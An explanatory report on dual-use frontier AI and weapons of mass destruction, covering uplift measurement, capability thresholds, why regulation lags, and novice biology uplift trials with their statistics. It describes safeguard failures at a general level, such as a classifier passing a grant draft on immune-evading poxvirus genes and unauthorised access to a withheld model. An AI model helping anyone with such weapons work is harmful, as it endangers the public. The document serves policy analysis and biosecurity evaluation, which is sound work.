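# Dual-use frontier AI and weapons of mass destruction: why regulation lags and how government and industry can coordinate

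## What dual-use frontier AI is and how it bears on weapons of mass destruction

Dual-use frontier AI consists of highly capable, general-purpose AI models that are useful for legitimate work but could also help someone cause serious harm. Governments applied the term "dual-use" to machine tools, industrial chemicals and laboratory cultures long before companies sold AI models. A general-purpose model, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini, has skills in many fields and is not trained for any single task. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones available at the time, so which models qualify changes quickly. Anthropic, for example, launched a new top model in June 2026 and had released two successors by mid-November.

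"Weapons of mass destruction" usually means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study from Amazon (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), gives working definitions of each. Chemical weapons injure through the toxic action of chemicals on the body. Biological weapons use living organisms, or toxins derived from them, to cause disease, death or contamination. Radiological weapons harm through ionising radiation without a nuclear explosion. Nuclear weapons release energy from fission or fusion.

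Much dangerous information is already in libraries and on the internet, so a model that repeats it has not necessarily made anyone more dangerous. Analysts therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much better a person does a task with AI than with other available resources such as the internet. Measuring it takes more than getting a harmful answer from a model, because testers also have to specify who the user is, what that user could have found without AI, and how large a difference counts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey that more than 100 experts helped guide, reports that uplift trials have given mixed results.

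A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous skill at which stronger safeguards or legal duties begin. Safeguards are measures to prevent misuse of a model's dangerous skills, such as refusals, filters, account bans and protection against theft. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemistry and biology. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity holds back work on novel weapons. Such thresholds can be hard to apply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one company for basing a threshold on "material uplift" to a non-expert without specifying how much uplift is material.

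### How capable the models are in December 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside evaluation of the model's dangerous skills. The model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about research and laboratory work, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. SecureBio ran the test without the biology classifiers, which are separate programs that flag or block dangerous requests or answers, and left refused questions out of the score. The score therefore measures what the model is able to answer, and a member of the public would get fewer answers. The model did worse than its predecessor on two other biology tests. OpenAI rates it High for biological and chemical capability and Critical for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High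 AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

Anthropic judged that its newest top model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which dates from 9 November, falls short of the CB-2 threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but also asked in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) what score would have met that threshold. Anthropic's test report, which Mowshowitz quotes, describes an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult research scenarios. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Yet no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at judging which technical details mattered.

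### The stages of a weapons effort

A weapons effort involves planning, obtaining materials and equipment, production, and delivery, and failure at any stage can end it. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted in its first update that AI helps more with some stages than others. Planning mostly involves finding information, comparing options and organizing scattered facts. Language models are good at this, and Bengio and colleagues conclude that they let novices find and understand relevant material faster than internet searches. Obtaining materials depends more on money, suppliers and legal controls, and production and delivery require practical skill.

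Practical skill is hard to get from a text. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) separates written knowledge from tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing. Following the sociologist Harry Collins, it distinguishes weak tacit knowledge, which someone could write down but nobody has; somatic knowledge, which depends on the hands and senses; and communal knowledge, which a working group shares and newcomers pick up by joining. The taxonomy also draws on earlier research that identified tacit knowledge as a binding constraint on weapons programmes. A programme with money and documents can still fail if it lacks people who have done the work before.

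Experts disagree about how far AI loosens this constraint. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Models can also advise a user in real time by video and audio. Cloud laboratories, which run automated experiments for remote customers, may give more people access to skills that used to be a barrier. But some experts argue that equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures still stop most novices. Written tests cannot settle the disagreement because they show that a model can put into words some of what specialists never wrote down, which is the weak form of tacit knowledge, but provide little evidence about manual skill.

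The balance also differs by weapon. For nuclear weapons, the main obstacle is material. The basic physics has been public for decades, but a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes industrial plant on a scale that only states have managed. The Amazon study's design reflects this, since its chemical and biological scenarios include production, while its nuclear scenario has participants plan how to acquire material and move it across a border. A small group without such material gains little from a model's advice, but a state that already has the plants might get help with engineering problems.

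Radiological weapons also depend on access to radioactive sources, though hospitals and industry use these every day. It is therefore a little surprising that Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only in radiological planning. However, they graded written plans, and nobody in the study had to obtain anything.

Knowledge and laboratory skill account for more of the difficulty of making biological weapons than of making nuclear ones. Organisms multiply, so the starting quantity can be small, and much of the equipment is common in universities and hospitals. Chemical weapons fall somewhere between the two. Governments control many of the starting chemicals, mass casualties take large quantities, and production endangers the people doing it. In an opinion article, *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) point out that making a nerve agent and making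 a virus have almost no steps in common. They want separate tests for each, and complain that developers concentrate on the lone terrorist trying to start a pandemic and neglect states, organised groups and chemical attacks. Bengio and colleagues likewise find that chemical risks have had less testing than biological ones.

### Why one model serves the vaccine researcher and the attacker

The knowledge that protects people from a disease or poison is largely knowledge of how it does harm. A weapon can also have medical uses. Botulinum toxin, which several nations pursued as a weapon, now treats migraine. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives the example of a system that improves chemical synthesis, which may support both medicines and toxic substances. Bengio and colleagues describe an early demonstration in which researchers took a tool built to make molecules less toxic and,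 with trivial changes, used it to make them more toxic.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user who reached Claude through an unauthorised reseller and had it draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The proposed project would identify which genes in the family of viruses that includes smallpox disable the immune response. Its stated aim was to weaken the virus, but the results would be equally useful to anyone wanting to preserve or strengthen it. Anthropic's classifiers let the application through because it focused on weakening the virus. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists in its biological cases meant harm, and they may not have known what their work was for. Most researchers in the Soviet Biopreparat programme, which employed thousands, believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

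Regulators therefore cannot usefully ban the product. They can prohibit nerve gas and leave aspirin on sale, but there is no separate weapons model to prohibit. Developers can block whole subjects, but this also blocks legitimate work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with broad biology blocks and then cut them by about 85% because they caught too much harmless work. Blocks on virology and toxicology stayed, although vaccine developers and poison specialists need those subjects.

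The remaining option is to sort users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model that the company offers in two forms. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that apply and pass a check. In its misuse report, Anthropic calls trusted user programmes the only safe way to offer frontier biological skills. The company has an interest in this conclusion because it sells such access, but its own cases of classifiers failing to separate good from bad purposes support it. Sorting users also requires a company that controls access to the model, which is not the case for open-weight models, because anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters.

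### Why hacking belongs to the subject

Hacking ability, the skill of finding and exploiting flaws in software, triggered most of what the US government did about frontier models in 2026, although it is not a CBRN weapon. Hacking requires no uranium or laboratory, because the code a model writes can be the finished tool. Anthropic's misuse report describes individual operators who attacked many victims at once, work that a year earlier would have taken a team of specialists. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model this rating after it found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working exploits for them.

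This skill is dual-use too, because defenders look for the same flaws in order to repair them. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes how hard it is to restrict attackers without slowing defenders down. Anthropic responded in June 2026 by giving a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers access to Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted, in collaboration with the US government, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Three days later, on 12 June (the date given in Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*), a US export-control directive led to the suspension of both Mythos 5 and its public counterpart, Fable 5.

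Restricting a model because of one skill also restricts all its other skills. Before the June launch, Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical and biological weapons. The suspension blocked access to that skill, but also to any help the two models were giving medical research.

### What companies and governments each hold

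Companies hold the models, including versions without safeguards, and the records of what users ask. When Anthropic searched a month of use it had linked to institutions of hostile states, it counted about 35 separate research projects, most of them normal civilian work. To its knowledge, no private company had published evidence of this kind before. The records have gaps because some users hide behind resellers. Companies can also do little beyond closing accounts and passing on what they know. Anthropic banned the operator of one reseller platform in May 2026, but the operator was back within days.

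Governments have weapons expertise and know more than industry about which groups are seeking weapons and what has defeated earlier attempts. Much of this information is classified. Governments can also investigate, prosecute and control exports. Some run bodies that test frontier models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) finds that the risk teams at these institutes consider a major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI help a credible concern, as do developers in their own model reports.

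AI companies and intelligence services each hold evidence the other lacks. A company may see a suspicious question without knowing whether the answer would work or whether the person asking is on a watch list. Testing the answer is difficult. Bengio and colleagues warn that a realistic uplift study, or its publication, may break national security law or the weapons treaties, so researchers measure uplift with harmless stand-in tasks. An intelligence service may know of a group's ambitions but be unable to see what its members type into a chatbot. Hersman and Nelson propose partnerships in which staff with security clearances would examine both kinds of evidence together. They also suspect that some companies have retreated from safety promises because they lack the classified data to keep them. This is plausible, but they offer no proof.

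### The kinds of rule

Six kinds of rule recur in proposals and in law.

- A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law required, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024.
- A disclosure duty obliges a company to report specified facts, for example test results or incidents, to an authority or to the public.
- An audit is a check by an outside party on whether a company does what it has promised or what the law demands.
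- Licensing makes an activity unlawful until a public authority permits it. A 2024 review by Convergence Analysis describes a proposal by Senator Mitt Romney to license powerful AI intended for chemical or biological engineering or nuclear development.
- An export control restricts the transfer of goods, software or knowledge to foreign countries or persons.
- A treaty binds the states that join it, and reaches companies only through the laws those states pass. The Biological Weapons Convention is one.

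Under a disclosure duty, a company decides for itself whether to release a model and reports on it, while under licensing it has to wait until officials have assessed the model, which they did not build. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management for general-purpose AI was still voluntary. Twelve companies had published or updated safety frameworks during 2025, and a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of those practices into legal requirements.

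## Why rules for general-purpose AI come after the capability

Decades before anyone sold a language model, scholars were explaining why regulation arrives late, and AI adds causes of its own. The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. A disclosure duty helps if officials lack facts, but if companies that wait lose ground to competitors, they need a rule that binds all of them at once.

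### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge gave the best-known explanation of why rules lag behind technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a government could still change a technology's course, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify the effort. By the time the harms are plain, businesses and households have come to depend on the technology and, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

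If Collingridge was right, a technology's harms should come to light only after wide use, and those who benefit from it should then obstruct control. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article covering about forty years of environmental and safety cases, finds that this happens often but not always. Americans were driving millions of cars before Arie Haagen-Smit traced Los Angeles smog to their exhaust in the 1950s. Late control can still work. Tighter limits on pollution from American coal power stations cut the estimated deaths it caused from 23,600 a year in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010. Nuclear power, which Collingridge saw as the clearest example of his dilemma, has killed far fewer people than coal. The article attributes this to the small number of plants, their competent operators, and the precautions engineers built into equipment and routines.

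The same article counts artificial intelligence among the hard cases because it is loosely defined and its risks depend on how people use it. That description fits general-purpose models, but the risk from weapons is more specific. A nerve agent affects the body in the same way no matter who designed it, so the mechanism of harm is already known. Few companies train frontier models, so the industry is more like nuclear power than driving. The main unknown is how much a particular model would help a particular attacker.

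People also disagree about what follows from the dilemma. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), a post from a blog that opposes most technology regulation, treats it as an argument for controlling technologies while they are young. Genus and Stirling describe a more flexible programme, in which Collingridge wanted decisions that people could correct, so he favoured keeping several technical options open and building many small units instead of a few very large ones. By that standard, a model on a company's own servers is fairly correctable, since the company can add a block or withdraw the model overnight, whereas the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies.

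### The pacing problem

Collingridge's dilemma would exist even if legislators worked quickly, because they lack knowledge. Lawyers use the term "pacing problem" for the difference in speed between technology and law. The business writer Larry Downes stated it as a law in 1998: "Social, political, and economic systems change incrementally, but technology changes exponentially" (quoted in Selby's 2010 review, *Larry Downes, The Laws of Disruption*). In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), the law professor Gary Marchant says he thinks the gap is widening from both sides, because technology is speeding up while legislatures deadlock, agencies struggle to revise their rules, and courts move slowly. As a result, obsolete rules govern some problems, and others have no meaningful oversight.

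American food law shows how a rule becomes obsolete. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals. Scientists soon came to think that at least half of all chemicals might cause cancer at very high doses. Agencies tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts made them apply the law as written until Congress changed it in 1996. The introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) compares such rules to a snapshot of something that is moving away.

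The difference in speed between government and AI development is a good explanation for the lag if governments are slow even when they agree on what to do, but the record in AI is mixed. The US export-control directive of June 2026 came three days after the launch of Mythos 5, so officials can act quickly when they already have a legal power that fits. New statutes take longer, but often because of disagreements that a faster legislature would still have. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* reports that bills on frontier AI, such as the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026, repeatedly stalled in committee because of partisanship, disputes over state law and fear of losing to China.

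### Skills that developers discover by testing

AI developers choose a model's training data, size and training goals, but they do not specify its skills in advance the way an aircraft engineer specifies range and load. They find out what the model can do by testing it. A legislator who wants a rule in place before a dangerous capability appears therefore has to describe a danger that nobody has yet observed.

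Tests can also miss capabilities, because a model may do better with a different prompt or extra tools. In 2022, two years after OpenAI released GPT-3, researchers found that models in the GPT-3 family solved far more arithmetic problems when told to reason step by step. A regulator who had tested such a model before then would have underestimated its ability to solve these problems.

Evidence for this explanation comes from cases where a dangerous skill surprises a developer after release. It is weaker if developers forecast the skill correctly or find it in time, as with Mythos 5, whose weapons-related skills Anthropic assessed before launch. No general federal rule on such models was in place when Anthropic made that assessment, so late discovery cannot be the whole cause.

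### Facts that officials lack

Companies hold much of the evidence a regulator needs. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company chose not to release it widely, but gave access to a few providers of critical infrastructure and committed $100 million to help them strengthen their systems. Just Security considers the choice reasonable but objects that no regulator could have required it, and that another company might choose differently.

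The disclosure laws in California and New York will test how much secrecy inside companies delays regulation. If secrecy is the main obstacle, substantive rules should follow once officials receive regular reports, and if legislators still do nothing, the main obstacle is something else. There is little evidence yet, because California's law took effect only in January 2026 and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

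Governments hold another part of the evidence and classify much of it. A sound threshold for weapons-related help depends on that evidence, but a public regulator normally has to give public reasons for its rules and cannot publish intelligence reports. If secrecy delays rules, thresholds should change noticeably once specialists with security clearances review them. Public evidence for this explanation is thin, partly because the best evidence would be secret. Hersman and Nelson suspect that companies lack the classified data they need, which would support the explanation but is unproven. Secrecy explains less of the delay in rules on hacking, because security researchers publish many of the flaws they find.

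### Rivalry

A company that holds back a model for more safety work may lose customers to one that does not. Game theorists describe this situation with four payoffs. Suppose two companies each decide whether to wait. Each gets R if both wait and P if neither does. If only one waits, it gets S and its rival gets T. The companies are in a trap when

T > R, P > S and R > P.

Each company then does better by releasing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both waited. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) extends the analysis to many players and argues that AI development has this structure when the payoffs meet the conditions.

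Companies meet repeatedly, which can make cooperation possible. Suppose each waits as long as the other has always waited, and otherwise releases for good. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value a company puts on the next round relative to the present one. In the textbook case, waiting is worthwhile if

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With payoffs of T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, δ must be at least 0.5 if each company immediately sees what the other has done. If a company can cheat for two rounds before anyone notices, the minimum rises to about 0.71. Both inspection and its speed therefore matter to any agreement between AI companies.

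Proof-checking software has verified Dasdan's theorems, but it cannot establish that real companies face these payoffs. Dasdan also presents an index that ranks governing transformative AI as a harder coordination problem than climate change or nuclear weapons. The scores depend on judgments about how strongly each condition applies, so the index is better treated as a summary of those judgments than as a measurement.

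One way to tell whether a company is in the trap is to ask what it would do if it were confident that its rivals would wait. If it would still release, it is in the trap and only enforcement will help, but assurance may be enough if it would wait too. The decision to withhold Mythos Preview is weak evidence against the trap, because Anthropic made it without any agreement. But this is one decision by one company, and Anthropic launched the more widely available Fable 5 within months.

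Governments make the same argument about each other. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites Vice President JD Vance's warning at the 2025 Paris summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and OpenAI's warning to the US government that China's ruling party was determined to overtake American companies by 2030. Abiri replies that a lead gained by abandoning safety does not last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. This is good evidence against a durable lead, but it also weakens the case for one country regulating alone. If rivals catch up within months, a rule that binds only American companies may delay the spread of a dangerous capability by only months.

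### An 18-month wait

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has the best-known measure of how quickly they improve. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), found that the horizon on largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months.

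The SAFE AI Act, a bill before the US Congress, would take effect 18 months after it passes. That is long enough for five doublings, a 32-fold increase. The best public models now reach about 27 hours. If the trend held, they would reach about 864 hours, or more than 21 working weeks, by the time the law applied.

The result is sensitive to the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), from January, gave slower rates.

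| Estimate of the doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (METR, whole period) | 2.8 | about 7-fold |
| 131 days (METR, since 2023) | 4.2 | about 18-fold |
| 3.6 months (Kinniment and colleagues) | 5 | 32-fold |

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. Even a 10% error in a doubling time of 3.6 months would give anything from 23-fold to 47-fold growth over 18 months. The horizons themselves were less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

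All these figures measure software work, not skill with weapons. Being able to complete software tasks that are 32 times longer does not make a model 32 times more helpful to someone growing a virus, who still needs materials and practical skill. The figures are more relevant to hacking, though METR's tasks do not test attacks either.

They may also overstate progress on ordinary work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google.

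Still, even sevenfold growth is hard for a drafter to allow for. A law would stay current longer if it named a kind of harm rather than a particular test score, which could be out of date on the day the law takes effect.

### The case for waiting

Some writers welcome the lag in regulation. Downes was one of them, according to Technology Liberation Front, and Selby notes Downes's general distrust of government regulation. The fullest recent legal argument is Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which traces how the public has reacted to new technologies, from the printing press and the elevator to ChatGPT. People first marvel at a technology, then fear it, then legislate, and Dickinson thinks laws written out of that fear do lasting damage.

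Legislators have to guess where a technology is going and tend to attach duties to whatever they can measure at the time. Critics of SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, complained that it used computing power as a proxy for danger. A bad proxy catches harmless models and misses dangerous ones. Large companies can pay for compliance and influence the details, so the rule may protect them from smaller competitors. Agencies then avoid revising the rule because the process is so laborious. Marchant cites this slowness to argue for more adaptable regulation, while Dickinson cites it to argue for fewer technology-specific rules.

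Rules can also burden useful science. When Anthropic's first biology blocks on Fable 5 proved too broad, the company could loosen them itself. If a statute had required the original blocks, biologists would have needed a legislature to change them.

Dickinson adds that, in the meantime, fraud, negligence and contract law apply to AI as they do to anything else, and judges can extend them case by case. Making a biological weapon is already a crime in the United States, whether or not the maker uses a chatbot.

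*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that a new AI capability in the laboratory has little effect until people and organisations adopt it. Adoption is gradual, so society has time to observe the early effects and adjust. Naam's comparison gives this some support, since even the companies that build the models get much less from them than the forecasts imply. Small, visible incidents before any large one would further support the argument, because regulators could learn from each.

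### Harm that allows no trial and error

*Social Control of Technological Risks* qualifies its own success stories by noting that regulation can catch up later only if nature can absorb early mistakes without sudden collapse or irreversible change. An engineered epidemic might not meet that condition, because the first serious incident could also be the worst.

Gradual adoption across many institutions is also less reassuring when the concern is weapons of mass destruction, because an attacker needs only one use that works. Hospitals and banks take years to adopt a technology because they have to retrain staff and satisfy auditors. An attacker doesn't face those institutional delays, though physical obstacles still slow an attack.

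General law has a similar weakness, because much of it takes effect after the harm is done. Dickinson's examples include defamation and deceptive consumer design, for which a court can order compensation. No AI company could compensate the victims of a pandemic, and the threat of prison may not deter someone who expects to die in the attack. Criminal law lets police intervene before an attack, but only if they learn of the plan.

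The absence of attacks so far proves little, because a few decades without a rare and very destructive event could reflect good management or luck. For the same reason, those who want early rules cannot easily point to a disaster that a rule prevented.

None of this justifies every precaution, since blocking vaccine research also causes deaths, and those are harder to count. The stronger argument for precaution is that nobody can reverse an epidemic the way a legislature can repeal a bad rule. Dickinson's worry about entrenchment still partly applies, though, because Congress took 38 years to correct the food-additive ban.

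In the 1970s, biologists paused early recombinant DNA experiments, which joined genetic material from different organisms, while experts assessed the danger. Work then resumed under stricter laboratory rules. It helped that public agencies funded much of the research and that the scientists formed a small, close community. Frontier AI companies are also few, but they rely on private money and compete for customers.

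Just Security proposes something similar for AI. Developers could train and test freely, but a regulator could pause a wide release if the model crossed a threshold defined by serious harm. This avoids using computing power as a proxy. It would not stop theft, however. Unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had never released widely.

Legislators can also plan for their own errors by giving a rule an expiry date or a fixed schedule of reviews. California regulators reviewed the state's 1990 mandate for zero-emission cars every two years, and repeatedly delayed and revised it. This process left carmakers uncertain and gave them reasons to stall, but it also let regulators adjust the mandate as estimates of what was feasible changed.

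## Trials of how much AI helps a novice do dangerous biology

A regulator deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards would want to know how much it helps someone who could not otherwise make a biological weapon. The quickest evidence comes from written tests of large language models (LLMs), such as the Virology Capabilities Test, on which OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of specialists in 2025. METR notes that companies could use such tests to help rule out danger when models scored below specialists, because a model that knew less than a specialist probably could not stand in for one. The tests stopped giving that reassurance once models scored higher.

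Even leaving aside manual skill, a high score does not show that a novice could get useful help from the model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that experts write such questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice a wrong answer. The questions are also short, while a laboratory project lasts for weeks and an early mistake can ruin all the work that follows.

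### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people with little biology experience could use the knowledge in AI models. Ten participants from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between AI and the internet alone. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, typically each did one longer computing task, either with AI or with the internet alone. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Participants with AI could consult several mid-2025 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare their answers.

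On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. The scores are low partly because an answer counts only if the person correctly judges every statement in a set of four to ten. The comparison may overstate how well the novices did relative to the experts, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

Zhang and colleagues report that AI made novices "4.16 times more accurate" across all eight sets of tasks, and a September 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats the phrase. The figure is an odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracies. Odds are p/(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers, so 5% accuracy means odds of about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.22, or an accuracy of about 18%. The paper's own estimate is a rise from about 5% to over 17%, which is still a large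 effect but makes novices roughly three and a half times as accurate.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% and novices using AI scored 25%. Participants also judged their own answers poorly. When those with AI were completely confident in an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time.

AI gave no advantage on one long virology task. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given both groups the key scientific paper, and AI's main benefit was finding the right source. The result is uncertain because they accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. If their explanation is right, a written test that supplies the background material may understate how much AI helps someone who starts without it.

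### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran the largest laboratory trial so far for Active Site, a research nonprofit. They recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off.

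Participants attempted five tasks. Three of them (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) together model the core of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The laboratory provided equipment and materials but no protocols, and participants had to work out for themselves what they needed.

The team registered its main measure, completion of all three core tasks, before the trial began. The staff who assessed samples did not know which group had produced them. After the trial the team lowered the pass mark for virus production fivefold, but it did so before learning who was in which group. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and advised on the design but did not control the design.

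The published percentages convert to these head counts:

| Task | AI group (77 people) | Internet group (76 people) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing human cells | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
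| Measuring RNA | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

Only nine people finished the core tasks, four with AI and five without. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would turn up about 76% of the time (P = 0.759). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant either. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the AI group did significantly better at growing cells (51 of 64 succeeded, against 40 of 64). The team didn't adjust for comparing several tasks, so this result could be luck.

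### How much nine completions can show

The 95% interval is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. For the core tasks it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have done anything from cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half. The numbers are so small that if six people in the AI group had finished instead of four, that group would have come out ahead.

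Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to finish. They planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, or about 14 and 31 people. A standard formula gives the number of participants needed in each group:

n ≈ 8.6 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in the two groups, and 8.6 corresponds to a 90% chance of detecting a real benefit and a 5% risk of a false alarm. Under the success rates assumed in planning, the trial needed about 72 people per group, close to the number recruited. It would have needed about 350 per group to detect a doubling from the internet group's observed rate of 6.6%. The team calculates that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

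The trial is more informative about the absolute difference between the groups. The 95% interval runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. This excludes the 21.6-point gain the team had planned for, so it is good evidence that mid-2025 models could not enable large numbers of novices to complete the workflow in eight weeks. It is much weaker evidence against AI doubling a small success rate, which would matter if many people tried.

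Intermediate steps gave the team more data. Active Site's plain-language summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, reports that the AI group did better at 16 of 17 steps, while the full paper reports 21 of 22. Either count makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. Based on a statistical model of how far each person got, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The AI group also successfully grew cells about six days sooner.

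The team pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is most likely, but the interval includes no benefit, and the team chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished.

Even the participants who finished did not show that they could make a virus from scratch. The trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of using the product of one in the next. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks and ask people for help, neither of which the trial allowed.

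### Bad advice or unskilled hands

How long the trial's result holds may depend on why models that had done well on written tests helped so little in the laboratory. If novices failed because they lacked manual skill, better models might not change the result much, but if they failed because the models gave them bad advice, the result could go out of date quickly.

Some evidence supports the first explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to ask what was going wrong, so some of them may have used the models badly.

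*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports another, smaller trial of practical skill, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Ten employees without laboratory experience were asked to make harmless bacteria produce proinsulin, from which the body makes insulin. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had the internet alone. Three of the five with AI completed the three-day procedure at the first attempt, as did one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. If AI had no effect, a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

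Romero-Severson and colleagues do not claim statistical significance, and they think researchers can learn more by watching where people get stuck. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT with voice and video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary by a researcher at the University of Virginia, points out that such a confident mistake can waste hours of lab work. Switching to o1 seemed to fix the problem, but users then complained that its answers were too long.

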